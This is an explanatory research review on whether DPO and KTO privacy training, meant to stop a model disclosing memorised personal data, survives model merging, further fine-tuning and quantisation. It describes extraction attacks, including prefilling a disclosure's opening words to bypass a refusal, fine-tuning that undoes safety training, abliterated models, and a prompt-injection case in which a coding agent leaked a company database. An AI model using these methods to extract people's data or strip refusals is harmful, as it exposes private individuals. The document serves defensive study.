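# Does privacy training by DPO and KTO survive model merging and further fine-tuning?

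## What is privacy alignment, and how are models changed after it?

Privacy alignment trains a language model to withhold personal data it could otherwise give. This is information that identifies someone, such as a name paired with an email address. Models can reproduce such data because they store some of the text they train on. Two methods for privacy alignment are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses single answers marked desirable or undesirable. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) built typical privacy pairs for DPO, in which the preferred answer leaves out a private identifier and the rejected answer reveals it.

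After a developer openly releases a model, other people usually train it further, merge it with other models or compress it, often without having seen the privacy training. The durability of that training is how much of its reduction in disclosure remains after such a change.

This discussion uses one invented example throughout. A company takes an open model and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts, here the company's own records. The records contain the email address of Ruth Calder, an accounts clerk, and the model learns it. Someone notices that the model gives her address to anyone who asks, so the company uses DPO to train it to decline. Some months later, another team wants a single assistant that knows the company and can write scripts, so it merges the model with a coding model from a public website. Does the merged model still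 decline to give out her address?

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Merger-as-a-Stealer*. They fine-tuned chat models until the models had memorised sets of 200 name and email pairs, then applied DPO or KTO to stop them disclosing the addresses. Finally, they merged these models with one built to attack, which is a harsher test than merging with a coding model.

### Memorisation and extraction

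A language model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next piece of text is, rather than in a file of addresses that someone could open and edit. It has memorised Ruth Calder's email address if, after words like "Ruth Calder's email is", the weights give the right characters a far higher probability than they would have without her record in the training data. Some memorisation is harmless, or useful. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term "unintended memorization" for the storing of sensitive details that do nothing obvious for the model's general ability. Researchers demonstrate it with canaries, which are invented secrets planted in the training data that they later try to extract.

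Extraction means getting personal items from the training data out of the model. In the simplest test, the tester gives the model the exact text that came before a personal item in the training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) calls this the true-prefix attack. If the model's most probable continuation is the item, the item is extractable. The extraction rate is the share of tested items that come out exactly. This measure can miss memorised content because a model may produce it in slightly altered form, as *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed.

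### Why company records are a bad thing to fine-tune on

The risk varies across the stages of a model's training. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have overstated the danger from pre-training, the first and largest stage, where a model reads a huge, varied corpus and sees most of it only a few times. Fine-tuning uses less data and repeats it more often, and it comes last, so its effects are fresh. *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that the amount memorised depends on the task.

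In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism. They split a dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the log-probabilities that the two models gave to a sensitive item. This comparison cancels out whatever both halves teach, such as what an email address looks like, and leaves the advantage of the model that saw the particular record. They interpret their results to mean that a model first learns what its examples have in common, and learns what is specific to each one, such as nearly all of an email address, only if training continues.

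One of their test sets is close to the Ruth Calder case. It consists of synthetic files on job applicants. The model reads a file and fills in the applicant's email, phone number and address, all of which are in the file, so it doesn't need to remember anything. The researchers then removed the file, left only the applicant's name and number, and measured what the model had remembered anyway. Memorisation was greater with small datasets and high learning rates. It also kept growing long after the model had stopped improving on held-out data, up to roughly ten times that point. Stopping early removed much of it. But developers use the average loss over all the text to decide when to stop, and that helps least with rare, unpredictable strings in otherwise ordinary prose. Most of these runs used small models, of about a billion parameters or fewer.

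In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) built medical and legal training sets to test how much personal information an outsider could recover. They took real questions and answers from Reddit, gave each questioner an invented identity, and used a language model to write further turns in which the assistant does a personal task for the user, such as drafting an email to a doctor containing the patient's date of birth and phone number. They ensured that the invented details appeared in the assistant's replies. Standard supervised fine-tuning computes its error on the replies only, so it trains the model directly on details there, while details in the user's message have only an indirect effect. Because every identity was synthetic, the base model could not have learned the associations earlier.

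The attacker knows a person's name and can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). He prompts the model with an unfinished phrase, such as "The email of Tonya Ramos is", and searches for the most probable endings. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the right answer was among his top 50 candidates.

| Model and data | Item sought | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
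|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | Email | 7.88 | 15.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | City | 11.08 | 15.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | Date of birth | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | Email | 6.12 | 14.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, medical | Email | 5.45 | 13.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, medical | City | 2.91 | 8.09 |

The table includes a "before" column because addresses tend to contain their owners' names, so a model can guess some of them without having memorized any. Fine-tuning on the records added about eight percentage points for medical emails, which is a real but modest leak. An attacker with fifty candidates does not know which is right, and the rate within the top five rose only from 2.54% to 4.64%. The attacker also would not see the probabilities if the service returned only text.

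However, the fine-tuned model's rate for emails reached 21.10% when the attacker knew the style of the training conversations and imitated it, using a generic complaint such as a headache in place of the patient's own. None of these models had privacy training, so the figures describe the leakage that DPO or KTO would have to prevent.

Keeping personal data out of the replies used for training does not fully prevent leaks either. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks where names occurred only in the input and were irrelevant to the output, including writing follow-up plans from German hospital discharge reports. Prompted with the preceding text and the first letter of the name, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave 25 correct names before fine-tuning and 91 after. The number of different names stayed at 15, so the model was repeating the same few names more often.

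The studies disagree about the effect of model size. Furukawa and Oprea found that fine-tuning added more leakage in larger Qwen models. For emails in the top five guesses, the change was −0.61 points at 3 billion parameters and +13.84 at 14 billion. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size once training stopped at the best point, and Szep's group found the increase less consistent at 8 to 12 billion parameters than in smaller models. The studies measured different things on different data, so it would be rash to assume that a bigger or smaller model is safer.

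### Recalled from the weights, or passed on from the context

Everything so far concerns data that a model recalls from its weights, but Ruth Calder's address can also leak from a model that never trained on it. Suppose the assistant manages the company's inbox, her address is in a message it has just processed, and a stranger writes in to ask for it. The address is now in the context, the material available to the model while it answers, which includes the conversation, stored memories and whatever its tools fetch. The model has to determine whether the stranger should have the address.

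Mireshghallah and Li treat leakage of training data and leakage from context as separate kinds of incident. In one case of leakage from context they describe, a malicious user tricked a coding agent with privileged access to a company database into reading private data and writing it back into a ticket, which exposed the whole database. They also found that, of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, nearly half dealt with the leakage of training data and about 2% with leakage through agents and their context.

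The usual standard for judging the second kind is contextual integrity, the theory that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that people respect privacy by judging what is appropriate to share, even though they remember secrets perfectly well. In this report, contextual privacy means the same judgement made by a model.

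A rule that works for one kind of disclosure can do harm when applied to the other. "Never output an email address" would protect Ruth Calder's address in the weights, but it would also stop the assistant from putting her own address at the foot of a letter when she asks. Furukawa and Oprea found a similar problem with scrubbing, which replaces personal data with placeholders before training. The scrubbing tool caught every email address but missed a large share of locations. Models trained on the scrubbed text put placeholders into replies that needed the real details. Only 64.3% of their medical replies and 84.8% of their legal replies were free of placeholders, compared with 100% for models trained on the original text. Such results give a company a reason to leave the data in and train the model afterwards to withhold it.

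### What people do to a released model

The most common change is more supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects prompts paired with the replies they want, and training adjusts the model's weights until it tends to give such replies. A hospital might do this to get summaries in its house style, or a hobbyist to get better stories. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models made this way account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Another 16% go to models with continued pre-training, which trains a model on more raw text, often to teach it a language or a subject. Modified models are also modified again, and further pre-training in this second round accounts for 7% of downloads in the same study.

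In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying example replies. A program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it where success is easy to check, as with code that must pass tests or arithmetic that must be correct.

Much of this training uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices that add to them. This needs far less memory than training all the weights, so people with one graphics card can do it. They can share the matrices as a separate file or permanently add them to the original weights. A variant, QLoRA, trains the extra matrices on top of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

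Merging combines the weights of several models of the same architecture into one model without further training. The simplest method averages the weights. Merging unrelated models usually produces a useless model, but merging works when the models descend from the same pre-trained model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that this is because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from that common start. Merging is attractive because the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models, and toolkits such as MergeKit let people use it without deep knowledge of the algorithms.

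A merge can combine models made for different purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) took twelve public models for each base model it used. The twelve for one small Llama model include models specialized in coding, mathematics and safety, one that evaluates offers from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and an "abliterated" model, hobbyists' term for one whose owner has edited the weights to stop it refusing requests. The twelve for a larger Llama model also include an abliterated model.

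Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A model that needed a server may then run on a laptop. People who quantise a model want to make it smaller without changing how it behaves.

### Why the protection might not last

These people don't intend to undo the company's privacy training, but their work doesn't require them to preserve it. The team that merges the two models in the example will probably try a few settings and keep the one that produces the model that writes the best scripts and still answers questions about the company. The coding scores won't show whether that model also gives out Ruth Calder's address again.

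To repair or even check the protection, the team would need data it is unlikely to have. The rejected response in a DPO privacy pair contains the secret. Yang and colleagues could use synthetic identifiers, but a company that trains its model to withhold real addresses may have those addresses in its training pairs, so it can hardly publish the pairs with the model. Testing for leaks has the same problem, because the tester has to know the secret to recognise it in the model's output. The company could test every later version itself, but only if it knew those versions existed.

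People who build on a model can't count on its documentation either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that model cards, the pages that describe each model, get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The study did not look at privacy notes in particular, but templates generally have no field for a warning as specific as "this model has memorised staff records and has been trained not to repeat them".

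All this is a reason to test whether the protection survives, but it doesn't show that the protection fails. A coding model isn't trained to give out email addresses, so averaging it in might leave the refusals intact. Much depends on how the privacy training changed the weights, and whether they still encode the address that the model refuses to give.

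## How do DPO and KTO teach a model to withhold personal data, and what do they leave in the weights?

DPO and KTO both change how probable a model's answers are. In the example, the company's model has Ruth Calder's email address in its weights, and the company wants to make a refusal likely and the address unlikely. Neither method has a step that finds and deletes the stored address, though training might destroy it as a side effect. If it doesn't, the address is protected only by the model's new tendency to refuse, and anyone who later weakens that tendency could bring the address back.

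### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns from their choices how to score an answer. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can aim at the same optimum without the second model or the reinforcement learning, by minimising one loss on the pairs themselves. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a training example, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. For a single pair, the DPO loss is:

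$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, say a request for Ruth Calder's email. The preferred answer $y_w$ is a refusal, and the rejected answer $y_l$ is "Ruth Calder's email is" followed by the address. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before DPO began. $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole refusal. The first fraction is therefore above 1 if training has made the refusal more probable, and the second is below 1 if training has made the disclosure less probable.

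The expression inside the large brackets is the margin, which measures how much more likely the refusal has become, relative to the disclosure, since training started. The function $\sigma$ maps the margin to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that value, so it approaches zero as the margin grows.

The constant $\beta$ comes from the older procedure, where it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The smaller $\beta$ is, the farther the model has to move from the reference model to gain the same margin.

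The gradient determines the direction and size of each update to the weights. With $m$ for the margin, it is:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Gradient descent pushes the probability of the refusal up and that of the disclosure down, and $\sigma(-m)$ scales the size of the push. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight rises towards 1 if the model shifts towards the disclosure and falls towards 0 as it shifts towards the refusal. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could cause the model to degenerate.

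### The address in numbers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the two answers have the invented log-probabilities below. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Answer | Reference model | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −6 (0.25%) | −1 (36.8%) | +5 |
| Disclosure of the true address | −2 (13.5%) | −12 (0.0006%) | −10 |

The refusal's log-probability has risen by 15 relative to the disclosure's, so the scaled margin is 1.5. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.201 and the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.18. The model now gives the address in about one answer in 160,000, down from more than one in eight. A company that tested its model by asking for the address a few hundred times would probably conclude that the problem was solved.

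A decoy is an invented address in the same style that was not in the model's training data. If the model gives the decoy a log-probability of −30 after privacy training, the true address, at −12, is still about 66 million times likelier. If the two are equally good guesses for someone who has never seen the company's records, only memorization explains a gap that large, so the association between the name and the address is still in the weights. A tester who can read the model's probabilities, as the attacker in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments could, might pick the true address out of a list even though the model almost never writes it.

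The gradient can also fade while disclosure is still more likely than refusal, because the margin measures only the change since the start of training. Suppose the model had memorised the address so well that the reference log-probabilities were −0.1 for the disclosure and −20 for the refusal. The same shift of 15 would again cut the weight to 0.18, but the disclosure would still be over a hundred times more likely than the refusal. With a smaller $\beta$, the weight falls more slowly. At $\beta = 0.01$, it would be 0.46 after the same shift.

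### The KTO loss

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted a method that could learn from answers someone had simply marked as good or bad. They borrowed its form from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and usually feel losses more keenly. In KTO, the outcome is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training:

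$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss for a single answer then depends on its label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\right] & \text{if the answer is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\right] & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ represents how far the whole model has drifted from the reference model. A desirable answer must gain more than this to count as an improvement, and an undesirable one must gain less. In the example, $r$ is +5 for the refusal and −10 for the disclosure. With $z_0$ at 0 and both $\lambda$ weights at 1, their losses fall from 0.5 each to 0.378 and 0.269. Raising $z_0$ to 2 increases the refusal's loss to 0.426 and reduces the disclosure's to 0.231.

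Measuring the drift exactly would require sampling answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the change in log-probability over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. If training made "I can't share that" more likely after every prompt, including a request to draft a letter, $z_0$ would rise, and KTO would give the refusal less credit for its increase in probability. In principle, this favours a model that refuses where it should over one that refuses everything, although the estimate is rough and the gradient doesn't pass through $z_0$.

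The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer control how much desirable and undesirable answers count in training. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when the desirable answers carried between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, that means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the undesirable answers more total weight for tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxicity. Withholding an address looks like such a task, but their benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics and coding, so the best setting for privacy remains unknown.

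KTO's gradient is strongest when an answer sits at the reference point and goes to zero as the answer moves far above or below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when feedback is noisy, since an example the model can't learn may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that it can also make KTO neglect examples that are hard but necessary. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly.

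DPO and KTO need different training data. For DPO, the company must pair every leak with a good answer to the same question. For KTO, it could go through its chat logs, marking each leaked address as undesirable and a selection of ordinary replies as desirable. The two groups can differ in size. In one experiment with Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers, adjusted how much each group counted in training to compensate, and still got a model that beat DPO's on general answer quality.

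They also found that KTO works best with a learning rate two to ten times that of DPO. A higher learning rate could change the weights more, which might affect whether the privacy training survives merging and further fine-tuning, but they didn't measure that.

### When DPO makes the refusal less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, training can reduce it while making both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Suppose that in the example the disclosure fell from −2 to −20 but the refusal also fell, from −6 to −8. The scaled margin would be 1.6 and the loss 0.184, lower than in the table, but the model would now give that refusal only once in about 3,000 answers. The lost probability shifts to other answers. Some may be harmless rewordings of the refusal, but others could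 still disclose personal data, such as the same address with "at" written out or a colleague's address.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect with one training prompt per run and single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. They then tried to use preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

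They traced the problem to pairs whose two answers look alike inside the model. They measure this similarity with the CHES score, which adds up the hidden embeddings (the vectors that the model computes as it reads each token) over each answer. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse in refusals and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) supports the diagnosis with a separate derivation, in which the answers' starting probabilities determine the size of the change and the similarity of their gradients determines its direction. A small test on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was consistent with this.

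Neither study used privacy pairs, but some privacy pairs seem likely to have this problem. In pairs like those that Yang, Liu and Li built, the two answers can differ only in the private identifier. Pairs that contrast a flat refusal with an answer giving an address should be safer. But developers can't judge a pair's safety from its wording alone, because Razin and colleagues found that comparing the tokens of the two answers did not reliably identify the pairs that caused the problem.

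KTO is less prone to this weakness because each desirable answer has its own term in the loss, so a fall in the address's probability can't make up for a fall in the refusal's. But Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate can lower the probability of desirable and undesirable answers together. If a refusal's probability fell far enough, the KTO gradient that raises it would also shrink.

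### Does the training remove the address or hide it?

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to select the right behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities, not to erase any of them. In one of their examples, developers may want the model to know about a misconception that half the population believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

The mathematics fits that goal. The model that best satisfies the objective behind DPO is:

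$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r^*$ is the score of an answer and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula rescales the reference model's probabilities. An answer that was possible before stays possible, however low its score, unless the score is infinitely low. If the score penalises all disclosures of email addresses equally, the ratio between the true address and a decoy stays exactly as it was. A pair that names the true address penalises that address in particular, so training may narrow the gap. But a developer who pushed too far would make the true address less likely than the decoys, and that would give it away too.

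This describes an ideal solution, and real training could change the weights differently. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small older model. They trained it to avoid toxic language, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

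The researchers first located the neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines what activates it and another that determines what it contributes when active. After DPO, both sets were almost identical to the originals. All the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons were intact but activated less often, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the model's internal state out of the region that activates them.

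Lee and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the effect. They multiplied by ten the weights that switch on seven of the toxic neurons. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, and the model's fluency did not get worse.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models of up to eight billion parameters. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, with the highest figure for GPT-2, the model Lee's group had used. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, which left a net reduction. The weights that determine what neurons contribute again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the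 originals. The two studies disagree about where DPO acts, but in both the change was slight and the toxic neurons remained. Both suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the change small.

This may not carry over to an email address. Toxicity is a broad trait that a simple classifier can detect in the model's internal state, whereas Ruth Calder's address is one fact about one person. DPO might suppress the address through a general tendency to refuse, or by weakening the specific link between her name and the address. Neither toxicity study examined personal data, so their evidence here is indirect.

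There is some reason to expect DPO to teach a general habit of refusing. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding the same vector to the model's hidden state for every prompt. The derivation is exact only at the token where the preferred and rejected answers first diverge, and it doesn't guarantee a shared direction if the competing tokens vary from pair to pair. In a set of privacy pairs, the refusals can all begin the same way even though the addresses differ. A model could fit most of these pairs by moving towards "I can't share" whenever someone asks for contact details, and every address could stay in the weights unchanged.

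### The first few tokens

If a refusal and a disclosure diverge at the first token, a model can learn to withhold the address by changing little more than its prediction of that token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in models trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful answers and measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

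They also showed that a refusal's opening words alone can prevent most harmful answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Conversely, as they supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models went from almost never producing harmful content to doing so more than half the time.

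The DPO loss doesn't distinguish shallow changes from deep ones, because it adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. In the example, the disclosure's original log-probability of −2 could consist of −0.5 for the opening, "Ruth Calder's email is", and −1.5 for the address. Training can reach −12 by lowering the opening to −10.5 and leaving the address at −1.5. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can then write the opening for it, and it would complete it with her address 22% of the time. If training had instead lowered the address to −11.5, this would work about once in 100,000 attempts, but the loss would be 0.201 in both cases. The true-prefix attack exploits the same weakness.

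DPO may affect later tokens in an answer more than the kinds of training Qi and colleagues used to explain the pattern. In supervised fine-tuning, people rarely write examples that start to give a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the rest of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises it. In DPO, by contrast, the rejected answer contains the whole disclosure, and the gradient lowers the probability of every token of the address. But the gradient shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, and a large drop in the probability of the rejected answer's opening can create that margin on its own. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which DPO shares with reinforcement learning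 from human feedback, encourages changes to only the first few tokens.

Later work suggests that safety training can have more than a superficial effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted a model partway through an answer and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This triggered stronger refusals than checking the prompt alone, and a simple classifier could read the model's assessment of the danger from its internal state at the marker. The model therefore still had the information it needed to refuse, but didn't use it until the marker was inserted. *ShallowDefend* (2026) shows that a different training design can change where in the response the effects of training appear. Its model assesses a request before committing to a decision, and the difference from the untrained model is spread over the assessment and peaks around the decision. Overwriting the decision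 could still make the reply safer or less safe, although training had also made the reply itself more robust.

Later training also does its first damage at the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights and to 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

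### The pull of earlier training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general explanation for such quick reversals. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. When a model of limited size has to compress several datasets, it does best overall by favouring the largest. They derive from this that training on a little new data worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end and pulled with the same force. The enormous pre-training corpus is a stiff spring that barely stretches, while the alignment data is a weak one that stretches a lot.

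They tested two consequences. The first is that moving a model back towards its earlier behaviour should be easier than moving it forward. They saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each saved version on the outputs of the others. Training backwards gave a lower loss than training forwards in every comparison, but the gap ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229).

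The second, which they call rebound, is that a model with more alignment training should revert faster. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more of the first kind of training started out better and declined faster before levelling off. In further tests, the rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the framework to individual training samples.

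These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the second stage trained the model to do the opposite of what it had just learned. Fine-tuning to add coding skills does not do this. The theory also depends on an assumption about the data's distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

The theory predicts that a disturbed model drifts back towards its pre-training, which did not include Ruth Calder's address. The model learned the address from the company's records, which are tiny compared with the pre-training data, and learned to withhold it from a set of privacy pairs that is probably smaller still. If the theory holds here, further training should wear away both the address and the privacy training, and the privacy training should go first. For a while, the model could still produce the address but would no longer withhold it. Someone whose address was widely available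 on the public web would be worse off, because the model would have learned it in pre-training and would be drifting back towards it.

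## How is persistence tested?

To test whether a model loses its privacy training before it loses the addresses it memorized, a tester has to measure the same model's leak rate at least three times: before the privacy training, after it, and after the later merge or fine-tuning. A low final rate alone could mean that the protection held, that the merge damaged the model's memory, or that the model had never memorized the addresses.

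A full test has six steps:

1. Plant invented personal records in the model by fine-tuning, or find real ones that it has already memorised.
2. Ask for every item and confirm that the model can produce it.
3. Train the model with DPO or KTO to withhold the items.
4. Ask again, with a fixed set of prompts (the probes) and fixed settings.
5. Merge, fine-tune or quantise the model, as someone would who knew nothing about the items.
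6. Repeat step 4 exactly.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, used much of this design on real data. They asked three models for 200 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the former energy company, then trained the models further by reinforcement learning and asked again in the same way. Their test has no step 3 because they studied models with ordinary instruction training.

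Planting records gives the tester more control, because the tester knows the model was trained on them and can build a second model that wasn't. But Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that fine-tuning models to plant the material for two common benchmarks made them substantially worse at following instructions, even before any attempt to remove it. A later test of general ability should therefore use the model with the planted records as its baseline.

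Step 2 can also exaggerate the effect of privacy training. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 addresses half the time, and the tester keeps the 500 or so that it gave on the first try. On a second try, the model will give only about half of those, even though it hasn't changed. A tester who compared the two results would wrongly attribute a 50% reduction to the privacy training. The tester can avoid this by choosing the items with one set of answers and measuring the starting rate with a fresh set.

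If the tester asks only about people in the privacy pairs, a good result may not extend to their coworkers. Szep and colleagues addressed this by training on one set of names and trying to extract a different set. They were testing a form of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

### What to count

Testers can measure disclosure in several ways. Much of the research on how well these methods work comes from studies of unlearning, so it provides indirect evidence about privacy alignment.

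| Measure | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Checks whether the answer contains the item, character for character | The same address with "at" written out |
| ROUGE-L | Scores the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with a reference answer | Whether the shared words include the secret |
| Recall in k tries | Asks k times and counts the item if any answer contains it | Whether the model gave it once or every time |
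| Free recall | Asks the model to list any addresses it knows | Items that come out only when someone asks by name |
| Log-likelihood | Reads the probability the model assigns to the true item | Whether an ordinary user would ever see it |
| Membership inference | Uses the model's confidence to judge whether a text was in the training data | Whether anyone can get the item out |
| Refusal rate | Counts answers containing phrases such as "I can't" | What the model gives away when it doesn't refuse |

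ROUGE-L is a poor metric for personal data. If the reference answer is "Ruth Calder's email is" followed by her address, a model that invents an address still matches four of the five words and scores 0.8.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well measures such as ROUGE and extraction strength detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on facts about fictional authors and 30 on similar material without those facts, then checked how often a model from the first group scored higher than one from the second. Chance would give 50%. The result was 79% for ROUGE and 92% for extraction strength. Extraction strength depends on how much of the true answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly, so it should also reveal when protection covers only the opening words of a reply.

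Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* on models that handle images as well as text, and got a different ranking. Compared with the earlier study, ROUGE-L rose to 87% and one membership test fell from 81% to 59%. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, was the most reliable overall. A measure that works on one kind of data and model may work poorly on another, so testers need to try it on models whose exposure to the data is known.

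Membership inference tests can also be unstable under quantisation. Dorna and colleagues checked whether each measure's result held after they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. Extraction strength scored 0.95 out of 1 for stability, while two of the membership inference tests scored 0.48. Someone using either of those two tests to study quantisation could mistake a change in the measure for a change in what the model remembers.

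Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form answers on hazardous knowledge. The multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark instantly, often made unlearning look more successful than it was.

The refusal rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is one of the least informative by itself. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's largest model, it was 8.78% both before and after the reinforcement learning, even though recall of the addresses more than doubled.

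### Why one answer is not enough

The usual extraction test generates one answer per prompt by greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at every step. This gives the same answer each time, so the test is easy to repeat, but it shows only whether that answer reveals the private information, not how likely the model is to reveal it. Chat services normally sample each token at random according to its probability, so users who ask again may get a different answer.

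If the model has a probability $p$ of disclosing an item in each sampled answer, the chance of at least one disclosure in $n$ independent answers is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

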